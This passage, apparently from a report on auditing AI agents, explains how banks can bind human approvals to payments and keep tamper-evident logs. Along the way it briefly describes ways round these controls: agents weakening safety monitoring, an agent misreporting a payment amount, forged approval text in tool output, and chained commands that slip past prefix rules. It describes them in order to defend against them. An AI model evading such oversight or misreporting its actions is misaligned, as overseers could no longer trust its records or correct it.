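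If an approver doesn't answer before a request times out, the record should state that the request expired without a decision, and what the software did as a result. Recording a refusal would attribute to the approver a judgment they did not make, and would distort any later count of how often they refuse.

If the gate does not respond, Oathpost lets an organisation choose whether the agent's software refuses the call or lets it run and writes a gap marker, an entry showing that the action took place without a decision. Shaw recommends refusal for every role in which the policy is binding, although it is not the product's default. Gap markers can cause double entries. In 65 cases during the tests, the agent's software stopped waiting and wrote a gap marker, and the gate then recorded a decision on the same call. Shaw suggests linking the two entries so that a reader can recognise them as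 one event.

An edit can make it unclear who wrote the request that ran. If Brandt corrects a payment, the record needs both versions, the time of the change, and her name as the person who made it. The corrected request should go through the rule check again, since a different rule may apply to the new amount. It may also need a second approver if the bank does not let the same person prepare and approve a payment.

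If the reviewer instead asks the agent to make the correction, the result is a new proposal. In the sample log from Cheng and colleagues, the reviewer asks for a new event date, and the software calls the model to generate the email again. The reviewer has not seen the new email, and the model may have changed other sentences along with the date, so the earlier response cannot count as approval of the text that is finally sent.

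Approvals become harder to trace when one agent hands work to another. Suppose an invoice agent obtains Brandt's approval and passes the payment to a second agent with access to the payment system. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) regard each such handover as a possible gap in accountability and a chance for an agent to gain powers that nobody meant it to have. They mention a governance model that records every delegation between agents as a separate relationship that others can verify cryptographically. In the bank's record, each handover would then have its own entry listing both agents, the task, the limits, the expiry time and the operation ID under which Brandt gave her approval.

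The gate in front of the payment system should also look up that approval itself, because an invoice agent that reports "Brandt has approved this" may have misread something or copied the sentence from a fraudulent invoice. Under LeanGuard's rule, text in a tool's output never counts as evidence of consent.

Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that a series of steps can have a combined effect that nobody considered when authorising them one by one. Separate entries for each handover do not solve this problem. Brandt might approve ten payments to ten suppliers without knowing that the same person owns all ten. Every entry would be correct, and the bank could discover the pattern only by reading the entries together.

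### Tying an approval to a single action

An approval has to identify the action it covers so exactly that it cannot release any other. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, a small change produces a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct two different requests with the same fingerprint. In the notation of Kodathala and colleagues, slightly simplified:

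*h* = H(canonical form of the request)

Here H is the hash function SHA-256 and *h* is the fingerprint. The canonical form is a fixed way of writing the request, with the fields in a set order and no optional spaces. Without it, two programs could write the same payment differently and get different fingerprints. The gate calculates *h* when it holds the request, stores it with Brandt's approval, and calculates it again just before the payment. If the two values differ, the gate blocks the payment.

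European rules on remote payments are a precedent. They require the customer's authentication code to be linked to the amount and the payee, as Kodathala and colleagues note. The customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

For the Northgate payment, a fingerprint of the arguments prevents the agent from using Brandt's approval to send 4,800 euros, but not from sending 480 euros twice, because the fingerprint matches both times. The approval must therefore also be single-use, so the gate marks it as used and rejects any later attempt to use it. An expiry time prevents the agent from holding an approval that Brandt gave in the morning and using it on Thursday, when the goods might already have been returned.

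If the tool call names only the supplier, somebody could still change Northgate's account number in the bank's database after Brandt's decision. The arguments, and so the fingerprint, would stay the same, but the money would go to another account. The gate therefore needs a second fingerprint, taken from the data the decision depends on, to check that those data have not changed. The bank must choose the data carefully, because if the fingerprint covered the whole supplier database, a new telephone number for any supplier would cancel every approval still waiting for payment.

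*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a worked design for single-use approval, with a language for writing agents' permissions and a program that enforces them. In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. An optional permit adds a reviewer's approval of that exact call. The permit contains the operation, the arguments, and the identity of each stored value that the agent uses as an argument.

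A call that needs approval must match an unused permit issued by a reviewer. It must also satisfy all the other rules, so a reviewer who approves sending the confidential version by mistake does not make it possible to send. If the call passes both checks, Agenra marks the permit as used before running the tool. The permit stays used even if the tool reports an error, because an email or a payment may already have gone out. This is inconvenient after a harmless failure, since the reviewer has to approve the call again.

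Agenra's matching is unusually strict. It rejects an old permit if the agent has already used it, edited the summary, or produced the summary again, even in exactly the same words. Each stored value's identity depends on where it came from, and a new computation creates a new value. Under this rule, Brandt's approval would lapse if the agent derived the same 480 euros again from another invoice.

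Shivakumar and colleagues prove that every call that needs a permit runs only after the policy has allowed it and the program has used up a matching permit from the same task, and that each permit allows at most one call. The proof assumes that only the trusted application can issue permits, stored values never change, every relevant call passes through the program, and calls run one at a time. It does not cover the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools, which must also be correct for the guarantee to hold. The program establishes that an approval existed and that the agent used it once, but it does not assess the reviewer's judgment.

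LeanGuard, whose core is also written in Lean, ties each approval to more of its context. Sankar and colleagues bind each confirmation to the action, its arguments, the resource it affects, the details the user saw, and a "revision", which is a fingerprint of the data on which permission depends. The call does not run if any of these no longer matches, if the user has withdrawn the confirmation, or if the agent has already used it. In one set of policies, sensitive actions also need a confirmation from the last ten minutes. In the bank example, a changed account number would change the revision and block the call, provided the revision covered account numbers.

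In customer service tests with simulated users, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls before they ran, 338 of them because the agent was about to change something without the customer's confirmation. The tests are weaker evidence about the confirmations themselves, because a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and some of the confirmations it generated were wrong. The proof does not cover the step from a conversation to a record of consent, and it assumes that the software reports the data accurately and that no important call bypasses the gate. The policies with the ten-minute limit ran in a setting where agents had no confirmations, so the tests did not measure whether ten minutes suits real approvers.

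### What the agent's stated reasoning adds

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, or attach an explanation to a request. Cheng and colleagues recommend including this reasoning in decision records, and it is useful in an investigation. Suppose the agent told Brandt that a new delivery had arrived, but the warehouse has no trace of one. The bank then knows that she decided on false information and has reason to check the documents the agent had read.

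Researchers disagree about whether an agent's recorded reasoning can show why it acted. Ojewale and colleagues argue that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. Khan and colleagues expect auditors to reconstruct "causal pathways" from a graph that includes the agent's intermediate reasoning. The more cautious view is better here, because the model also generates the explanation, which can be plausible without having influenced the action. If "the invoice matches the order" appears before a payment, the record proves that the agent produced the sentence first, but not that it compared the two documents or would have held the payment back if they had differed.

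To find out what caused the agent to propose a payment, an investigator has to experiment. The bank could run the same version of the agent with the same instructions, alter the invoice, and see whether the agent still proposes the payment. It would have to repeat the test many times because a model's output can vary between runs. This is possible only if the record preserves the deployment ID and the documents available to the agent. Even then, the experiment shows how the agent tends to behave, which does not fully explain why it proposed a payment on a particular occasion.

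The record should therefore include the stated reasoning as the agent's own statement, separate from facts that other software has established. Kodathala and colleagues leave the reasoning out of the description they use to calculate the fingerprint, so the approval covers the payment but not the reasoning. The bank may also need to restrict access to the reasoning and delete it sooner than the other fields, since it can contain personal details the agent came across during its work.

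### The record of the first Northgate payment

The table contains a complete record for the hypothetical payment, made on Monday 12 January 2026. Every entry also carries the operation ID P-7731. The fingerprints are shortened.

| Event and time | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request, 10:12:07 | **Agent:** supplier payments agent, deployment D-31, acting for the payments department. **Call:** release payment; payee Northgate Supplies; 480.00 euros. **Looked up by the bank's software:** account ending 7730; open invoice N-2291. **Fingerprint of the call:** 5c1e…a9. **Agent's statement, unverified:** "Invoice matches the order." |
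| Rule check, 10:12:08 | **Policy:** supplier payments, version 14. **Rule 3,** every supplier payment needs one approver: applies. **Rule 5,** payments above 10,000 euros need a second approver: does not apply. **Rule 8,** payee must be a registered supplier: passed. **Rules not evaluated:** none. **Result:** hold for approval. **Fingerprint of the account and invoice data:** 88f2…0d. |
| Decision, 10:14:31 | **Approver:** Helen Brandt, personal login. **Authority:** may approve supplier payments up to 5,000 euros, under delegation letter 112, valid since 1 September 2025. **Shown:** payee, account, amount, invoice and the agent's statement, on approval screen version 6. **Decision:** approved without changes. **Reason:** "Delivery received." **Covers:** call 5c1e…a9 with data 88f2…0d, once, until 10:24:31. |
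| Execution, 10:15:02 | **Checks:** both fingerprints match; approval unspent and in time. **Approval marked as spent:** 10:15:02. **Sent to the payment system:** Northgate Supplies, account ending 7730, 480.00 euros. |
| Outcome, 10:15:03 | **Result:** success. **Payment system's reference:** T-90417. **Paid:** 480.00 euros to the account ending 7730. |

In January 2028, the supervisor picks a payment of 480 euros to Northgate Supplies, reference T-90417, from an old account statement. The supervisor uses the reference to find the outcome event, then uses the operation ID in that event to find the other four events.

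The supervisor first checks whether the payment needed approval. According to the rule check entry, it did, under rule 3 of version 14. The supervisor asks the bank for that version and confirms that it was in force on 12 January 2026 and that rule 3 covers all supplier payments. If the gate had let the payment through without approval, the same entry would contain the rule that permitted it.

The decision event names Brandt and her limit of 5,000 euros. She has since moved to another department and can no longer approve payments, so the current staff directory would be misleading, but delegation letter 112 shows that she had the authority on the day of the decision. To learn what she saw, the supervisor opens version 6 of the approval screen with the stored values. The account number and the invoice are visible, and the agent's statement appears in a separate box marked unverified.

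Finally, the supervisor compares what Brandt allowed with what the bank paid. The recalculated fingerprint of the stored call is 5c1e…a9, which matches the value in Brandt's approval. The payee, account and amount in the execution event match those in the request and in the account statement, which comes from a different system. The approval was 31 seconds old when the gate used it.

The supervisor then reads the next Northgate line, a second payment of 480 euros on Monday 19 January. This call has the same fingerprint as the first because the payee and amount have not changed. But the gate used up Brandt's approval at 10:15:02 the week before, so the second payment needs either its own decision event or a reference to a standing approval that covered it.

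## Keeping the records complete and unaltered

The supervisor could follow the first Northgate payment through its five events only because nobody had changed or removed them in two years. But the bank holds those records, and it would have a motive to change them if they showed a payment without approval. An outsider needs a way to check the records without trusting the bank. Most of the techniques for this are older than AI agents.

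### How a hash chain works

A hash chain links the entries of a log using the kind of fingerprint that ties Brandt's approval to one payment. When the software writes an entry, it includes the fingerprint of the entry before. Each fingerprint therefore depends on the entry's own text and, indirectly, on every earlier entry:

*h*(*n*) = H(text of entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

Suppose the agent again requests 480 euros for Northgate one Monday in March. Brandt refuses because the bank has already paid the invoice, but a fault in the gate releases the money anyway. The log gains three entries. Fingerprints of this kind have 64 characters but are shortened here to four.

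| Entry | Text | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry, calculated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent requests 480 euros for Northgate | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 10:05, Brandt refuses | 3fa1 | b872 |
| 3 | 10:06, 480 euros paid to Northgate | b872 | 0c5e |

An employee who wants to hide the fault changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. When an auditor's program recalculates that entry's fingerprint, it gets 61d9. Entry 3 still contains b872, so the program reports a break between the two entries.

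The employee could also put 61d9 into entry 3. That would change entry 3's fingerprint from 0c5e to e417, so the employee would have to update a fourth entry and every entry after it. A short program can do this quickly, and the forged chain would then be as consistent as the original. To expose the forgery, somebody beyond the employee's reach must have kept a genuine fingerprint from entry 2 or later, such as 0c5e.

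The newest entry is the easiest to change without detection because no later entry contains its fingerprint. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. When only a hash chain protected the log, their checking program found nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the final event both times.

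### Signatures, Merkle trees, write-once storage and anchoring

If the gate signs each entry with a private key, the employee cannot produce a valid signature for the altered entry, even after recalculating the whole chain. A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true or was signed at the stated time. A bank that holds the key can also rewrite its records and sign the new version.

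A Merkle tree lets the bank prove that one entry belongs to a log without handing over the rest. The software combines the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. For four entries with fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

root = H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) )

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the bank gives the supervisor that entry, *a*, and H(*c*, *d*). The supervisor calculates *b* from the entry, uses these values to calculate the root, and compares the result with the root the bank published earlier. Doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of 10,000 entries needs at most 14. A related proof can show that today's log begins with yesterday's log, unchanged. However, the bank could keep two logs, each with a valid tree, and show one to the supervisor and the other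 to its auditors.

Write-once storage prevents entries from being overwritten or deleted, usually until a set date, whereas a hash chain only makes changes detectable. However, write-once storage preserves false entries as well as true ones, and its protection depends on who administers it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audit.

To let outsiders check its log for changes, the bank can anchor it by regularly giving the latest root to a party it does not control. If the bank later presents a different history for that period, the roots will not match. A matching root proves that the records existed in their current form when the bank anchored them. The outside party receives only a fingerprint, so it cannot judge whether the records are true or restore them if the bank loses them. The bank can also still alter entries written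 since the last anchor without causing a mismatch.

Anchors can go to a timestamp authority, which signs a fingerprint together with the time; to a transparency log, an append-only register that others can check; or to a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the first two require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. A blockchain is useful in disputes between organisations that have made no such agreement. A bank and its supervisor can agree on a timestamp authority, so the Northgate payments hardly justify a blockchain.

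### Two recent systems

The Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring. It writes one event for each action, with eight parts: the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had used, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. The approval part contains the approver's identity, the prompt the approver saw and the time. The paper recommends that in real deployments this part also include a signature tying the approver to that action. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

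In its standard configuration, the recorder groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree and chains the tree's root to the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It then sends the 32-byte result to a blockchain as an anchor linked to the previous anchor. In tests with simulated events on one computer, recording took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in 100 took roughly 30 milliseconds because the software was closing a batch and signing the anchor.

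At the fees the paper assumes, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the agent produced one event per second, up to 100 seconds of events could be unanchored at any moment. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

With Merkle trees, the checking program found every edit, deletion and reordering in the test, including those at the end of the log, and raised no false alarms. It could recognise a second, conflicting version of the log only by comparing it with the anchored roots. The separate fields also made records easier to find. In a simulated incident, a text search of plain logs for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the policy field returned only the correct record.

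The tests included only 38 events from real agents, all from coding tasks and none involving an approval. The recorder is also not designed to ensure a complete log, and an action that bypasses it leaves no visible gap. An operator could delay anchoring to gain time to alter the records, so someone outside has to notice when an anchor is late.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people who run agents on their own computers, where no company keeps a central log, are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what the agents did. In Zhang's system, PunkGo, a single program called the kernel checks each action against the agent's permissions and adds it to a log that uses a Merkle tree. If a rule requires human approval, the kernel logs the request before the person answers, then logs the answer. After an approval, it checks the agent's permissions again because they may have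 changed during the wait.

The median time per action was 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel handled about 400 actions per second. A proof for one entry among 10,000 was 448 bytes. Generating it took 19 milliseconds, and this time grew with the log, so a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. To test whether tampering would be detected, Zhang submitted five actions, then altered the third directly in the database. The entry's fingerprint no longer matched the tree, and the proof failed as intended.

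Several of PunkGo's design choices would cause trouble in a bank. The kernel blocks actions outside an agent's permissions but does not log them, so an auditor could not see that an agent had repeatedly tried to reach a forbidden account. Zhang mentions logging such attempts as a possible extension. The kernel also treats a request that times out as a rejection, which makes it hard to tell whether the approver refused or did not respond. More seriously, someone with full administrator rights can stop the kernel, change the database and rebuild the tree. Zhang proposes protected hardware and outside anchoring to prevent this, but has not built either.

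In PunkGo, the agent runs each command itself and reports the result to the kernel, which checks the report's format but not whether it is true. An agent could release 4,800 euros and report 480, and the log would preserve the false amount with a valid proof.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

A common format would let auditors check logs from different makers with the same tools. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one as an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF lists it as an individual submission that is not in any of the streams that lead to publication. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the 19 August revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

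The revised draft requires twelve fields in every record:

- the record's ID and time;
- the agent's ID and software version;
- the session, the type of action and its details;
- the outcome, and how well others have verified the agent's identity;
- the ID and fingerprint of the previous record;
- whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

Sharif added the last field because a log written after a payment cannot show that any check took place beforehand. Under the revision, software must record a refusal, or a referral to a person, before the action can run. Systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act must record every movement of money before it happens and are expected to record it again afterward. Readers need this field to interpret the outcome "success", which means permission to proceed in the earlier record and a completed action in the later one.

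None of the twelve fields records a human approver. An optional field covers a person who intervened in or overrode an action, but it does not clearly cover Brandt's ordinary approval. In the draft's example, the agent approves a transfer of 500 pounds under a payment policy, with no person involved. A bank could therefore follow the format exactly and still be unable to show who approved a payment, unless it added the decision fields of a full approval record.

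Following the draft also does not amount to complying with the AI Act. The draft's checklist presents some log contents as general requirements of Article 12, although the Act requires them only for remote biometric identification. It also gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties, which the EU has since postponed.

No IETF working group on auditing agents has formed yet. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session to set up one that would standardise records connecting a user's intent, delegation, authorisation and the resulting actions. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. Supporters have continued the work, and *Decision Records* (2026), an individual draft from August, describes itself as preparation for the proposed group. A bank that adopts any of these formats should expect it to change.

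### Who controls the log

An agent should not keep the only record of its own actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that such a record can help with monitoring but cannot give a third party proof that the agent's side cannot later deny. They want a separate service to sign and store the records. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another internet draft, similarly has the platform that operates the log sign the entries with a key the agent does not have, so the agent cannot forge them.

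OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, so the danger is real. At the bank, the agent should have no permission to change the log, the gate's settings or the software that writes the entries. If the log becomes unavailable, the gate should hold payments. Otherwise an agent or a person could make unrecorded payments by causing the log to fail.

The same restrictions should apply to Brandt. If she could edit the log, she could add an approval after a payment had gone wrong, or remove one she regretted. Her decision should reach the log only through the approval screen, and to correct it, she should add a new entry and leave the old one in place. Neither she nor her manager in the payments department should be able to pause logging, because the manager may have the same interest in hiding a mistake.

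The people who maintain the log may be able to alter it, so Sharif recommends keeping one copy that the agent's operator can search and a second, append-only copy held by a different party, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. The two parties compare the copies every hour or every day. An employee in payments who altered the searchable copy would then need help from compliance to hide the change. If the bank also anchors the second copy externally, the two departments cannot rewrite the anchored part unnoticed even if they work together.

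These measures protect only entries that already exist. A payment that bypasses the gate never enters the log, so the chain stays intact and the entry numbers show no gap. The bank can make a bypass difficult by giving the agent credentials for the payment system only through the gate. To find any payment that still gets past, it has to rely on the comparison with account statements.

That comparison works because the payment system keeps its own records. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the user's side, the agent and the outside service likewise each record their part, and the service records the request it received instead of relying on the agent's account of it. If an agent sent 4,800 euros but reported 480, its report would contradict the payment system's record. Neither set of records would show that a supplier's invoice was fraudulent, since both would correctly describe the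 payment that was made.

Attestation, another safeguard, uses evidence from the computer itself to show which software wrote a record and how that software was configured at the time. It could show that the bank had not replaced the gate with a version that skipped certain payments. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest adding attestation to their recorder in future work and note that stolen attestation keys would remain a risk. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture fails if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude.

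### Long retention and personal data

Some records must be kept for years, but the GDPR allows the bank to keep personal data only as long as it needs them. Storage is seldom a problem, since Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. Deleting personal data is harder, because a lawful deletion looks the same as a cover-up in a log designed to make deletion detectable. If the bank's credit agent had written an applicant's income into entry 2 of a chain, deleting that entry would break the link to entry 3.

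The usual remedy is to put only a fingerprint of the personal data in the log and keep the data in a separate store. The bank can then delete the data on schedule without breaking the chain. Until then, an auditor can check the data against the fingerprint. Sharif's draft goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records.

But fingerprints of short or predictable data protect privacy poorly. An outsider who knows how the software formats an income could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible income and look for a match. The draft asserts that nobody can recover the original content from its fingerprints, but it also tells organisations to look for personal data "even in hashed form". A bank can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to the data before calculating the fingerprint, storing that value with the data, and deleting both together.

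The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event's content with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. Destroying keys can also make content unreadable without altering the log. Deleting one event's key is not enough, however, because the software can derive it again from the key for the whole batch. The bank would have to destroy or replace the batch key and find another way to preserve access to the other events. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. In their view, compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining data reveal.

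If personal data have already entered the log, Sharif proposes replacing the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the ID, time and links but gives the reason for deletion instead of the content. The fingerprint stored in the next record will not match the tombstone, so the tombstone also contains the original record's fingerprint, and the checking program accepts the break. An employee could abuse this by removing an awkward refusal and giving data protection as the reason. The bank should therefore require a second person to authorise each tombstone and should log that authorisation.

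A log can reveal information about people even if it contains no content. Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that registering a fingerprint with an outside service discloses that an interaction took place and when, and that if the same ID appears in several services, they can connect one person's activities. They suggest using different identifiers for different services where nobody needs to connect those activities. Anchoring one root for a whole batch also discloses less than registering each payment separately.

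Deleting the content of an approval also weakens the audit, because the remaining fingerprint proves only that some record existed, and a supervisor can no longer read what the approver allowed. Brandt's name is personal data too. If the log identifies her only by a pseudonym, as Sharif recommends for people who intervene, the bank must keep the list that connects the pseudonym to her. Zhang notes that legal duties to keep logs may override a request for erasure. For the Northgate payment, the bank should keep Brandt's identity, her authority and the exact payment readable for as long as it may have to prove the approval. It should store anything it means to delete sooner, such as the agent's stated reasoning, separately from the start.

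## When two requests count as identical

Whether a second request repeats the first depends on what the bank chooses to compare. The Northgate payments of 12 and 19 January have the same fingerprint because the gate calculated it from only the payee and the amount. If the gate had also used the invoice number, the fingerprints would probably have differed. If it had used only the name of the tool, the Northgate payments would have matched all payments to other suppliers.

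A match key is the set of features that software compares to decide whether an earlier approval covers a new action. The table lists four keys, from loosest to strictest, and the actions each would allow if Brandt had made her 12 January approval a standing one.

| Match key | What has to match | What the standing approval would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The operation | Any sum to any supplier |
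| Command prefix | The operation and the beginning of its instructions | Any sum to Northgate, if the payee comes before the amount |
| Exact arguments | The operation and every argument | 480 euros to Northgate, any number of times |
| Exact arguments and unchanged circumstances | The operation, every argument and chosen facts outside the call | 480 euros to Northgate while, for example, its account number stays the same |

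### How current products match requests

Coding agents offer the clearest examples, because their makers publish the rules for matching stored approvals. GitLab's tool governance settings use the loosest rule, matching only the tool's name. By default, read-only tools run without approval, while tools that write or delete need it. If an administrator changes a tool that writes to Always Allow, the agent can call it with any arguments without approval.

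GitLab's assistant, Duo, also remembers approvals that users give while they work. A GitLab development plan, *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, describes two ways to match a request to an earlier approval. For tools that search or read files, Duo matches the tool's name. For tools that run commands or change files, it compares fingerprints of the calls to check that the arguments are exactly the same, so a user who has approved "npm install", which installs software packages, still gets a prompt for any other command. GitLab later added wildcard approvals, which let a user allow all npm commands for the rest of a session. The plan also mentions a gap in the audit trail, which was that only the program on the user's computer at first reported which kinds of approval a user had given. GitLab has since added audit events on its servers.

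OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, describes experimental rules that match commands by prefix. Codex treats a command as a list of words and compares the first few with a stored pattern. The pattern "gh pr view", which displays a proposed code change, matches "gh pr view 7888" with or without further options. It does not match "gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888", which also displays a proposed change, because an option comes between "pr" and "view". Codex can suggest a prefix when it asks for permission, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it.

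In Claude Code, a rule without an asterisk matches one exact command. The position of an asterisk determines how much a rule allows. "git log *" permits only commands that show a project's history, while "git *" permits every command of the version control program git, including ones that can destroy work. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. A rule that allows downloads from "http://github.com/" does not match the same address with "https", so the user gets an unnecessary prompt. The rule "devbox run *" matches too much because it allows any command after those two words, including one that deletes files.

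Claude Code's saved rules are coarser for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When Claude Code loads a settings file, it skips any rule that specifies arguments for such a tool. If the bank connected its payment system this way, a saved rule could allow the payment tool, but could not restrict the payee to Northgate or the amount to 480 euros. The bank would have to add its own check for those limits.

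Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, can test a tool's arguments against a pattern, according to Google's *Policy engine*. When it checks whether an earlier approval covers a new call, it also considers the mode in which the user is working. If a user permanently approves a tool in the mode that edits files automatically, the approval does not apply in the standard mode, where the user expects more prompts. An approval given in the read-only planning mode applies in every mode, because Google treats it as a deliberate decision to trust the tool everywhere.

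Matching by prefix is a problem when an agent chains commands, because a harmless command can be followed by a harmful one. Codex and Claude Code split simple chains and check each command separately. A rule allowing "git add" would not let Codex run "git add . && rm -rf /", because no such rule covers the second command, which deletes files. IMDA gives an example of how Tencent's CodeBuddy handles suspicious commands. A developer has allowed the agent to fetch a documentation page with "curl https://example.com/api-docs". If a later request begins with the same text but adds a command that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. Whether two requests match therefore depends partly on a judgment about risk, and IMDA gives no figures for how often that judgment is right.

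### The same text with different effects

All these products mainly compare what the agent wrote. That is often enough for a command such as "npm test", because running a program's tests twice usually does no harm. But paying a supplier twice is harmful, and an exact repeat of a payment can be a sign of an error.

Suppose Northgate sends invoice N-2291 again on 14 January as a reminder, because it hasn't noticed that the bank paid it two days earlier. The agent reads the reminder and requests a payment of 480 euros to Northgate Supplies. The call has the same fingerprint as the one Brandt approved, so a standing approval keyed on exact arguments would allow the duplicate payment.

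If the invoice number also had to match, a duplicate payment would still count as identical to the approved one, but next week's genuine payment would not, because it has a new invoice number. A usable rule for supplier payments has to require some features, such as the payee and the account, to stay the same and others to be new. For instance, the approval gate could check that the invoice is open and that no earlier payment has used it.

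*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes a stored authorisation that identifies the agent, the action, the resource and the important parameters. It can also contain an "idempotency reference", which labels one intended operation so that a system can recognise a second attempt at it. If the invoice number were the label, the gate would refuse a second payment of N-2291 but accept the next invoice. It would not catch a bill that Northgate had mistakenly issued twice under different numbers. To catch that, the bank would have to compare the invoices with its deliveries.

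The payee's bank details may also change. A single-use approval that expires after ten minutes leaves little time for this, but a standing approval can leave months. Suppose an employee receives an email on Friday 30 January, apparently from Northgate, and enters a new account for the supplier. Monday's request would look the same as usual, but the money would go to an account that Brandt has never seen.

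In the same paper, the basis of each approval has a version number, which the organisation can raise when a relevant fact changes. The gate then rejects approvals that carry the old number, even if the agent's general authority has not changed. At the bank, a new account number would suspend the standing approval, and Monday's request would go to Brandt. Asking her is better than refusing outright, because suppliers sometimes change banks.

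The circumstances of a request include the agent itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an authorisation remains valid after a change in the model, the harness around it, its memory, its delegations to other agents or the phase of its task. Granting access for a whole session ignores these changes, while confirming every action takes account of them but requires the most prompts. As a middle course, the paper proposes that the organisation specify for each task which changes end an approval, and that nothing at runtime be able to extend the limit the user set. If the bank replaced the model behind its payments agent in March, the requests might read exactly as before, but they would come from a system Brandt had no experience of when she gave her approval.

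Some developers do not see the passage of time as a problem. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a proposal for Duo, would store users' approvals in a file and reload them for each new session. The proposal argues that repeated requests add friction but no security benefit when the user has already deliberately decided to trust a tool. However, *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that stored approvals can let harmful actions through once circumstances change.

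Even a key that covers the invoice and the account may not limit the total paid. Suppose the agent requests 480 euros for Northgate forty times in one day, each time for a different open invoice. Every request has the right payee, account and amount, and none of the invoices has been used before. The payments total 19,200 euros. Brandt's limit is 5,000, so she could not have approved that sum as a single payment, but her standing approval would release it in forty parts.

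To detect this, the gate has to compare each request with what the agent has already done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a gate check the number of earlier executions and the state of the workflow, because a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. The paper also warns that frequent requests cause fatigue and encourage people to grant broad approvals just to stop the prompts. A stricter match key can thus lead users to replace it with a looser one, much as GitLab added wildcards to its exact matching.

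### ConLeash and matching by boundary

Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that five widely used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI still tended towards one of two extremes in mid-2026. Some gave users close control but interrupted them often, while others left decisions to a model reviewer that users could hardly inspect or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve one in advance.

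Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present a system called ConLeash that aims for the middle. It intercepts calls to MCP tools and compares what they can reach and do, instead of comparing their text. ConLeash describes every call by a boundary with four dimensions:

- **input:** where the data come from, such as one file, its folder, the whole computer or the internet;
- **output:** where the data go, for example into the agent's own working memory or to an outside address;
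- **sensitivity:** whether the data include anything sensitive;
- **effects:** whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs programs.

The values in each dimension have an order. One file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer, and permission to read is narrower than permission to read and write. A new call falls within an approved boundary only if it is no wider in any dimension. With ⊑ for "is no wider than", and a prime (′) marking the approved boundary, the rule is:

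call ⊑ approved boundary if and only if input ⊑ input′, output ⊑ output′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

In the paper's main example, an agent looks for prices to answer a customer's inquiry. The user allows it to search the folder "/project/sales/". The approved boundary then covers reading ordinary files in that folder into the agent's memory, and further searches there need no prompt. When the agent tries to search "/home/", the input is wider than the user has allowed, so ConLeash prompts the user. It would also prompt the user if the agent tried to delete a file in the sales folder, because the effect would be wider even though the location was the same.

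When several stored rules cover a call, ConLeash finds the most specific ones and applies their decision if they agree. If they conflict, or if no rule covers the call, it asks the user. Users can also set bans in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", that no later approval overrides. To enforce these bans, ConLeash tracks sensitive data from step to step. If the agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, the archive still counts as sensitive and ConLeash blocks the email.

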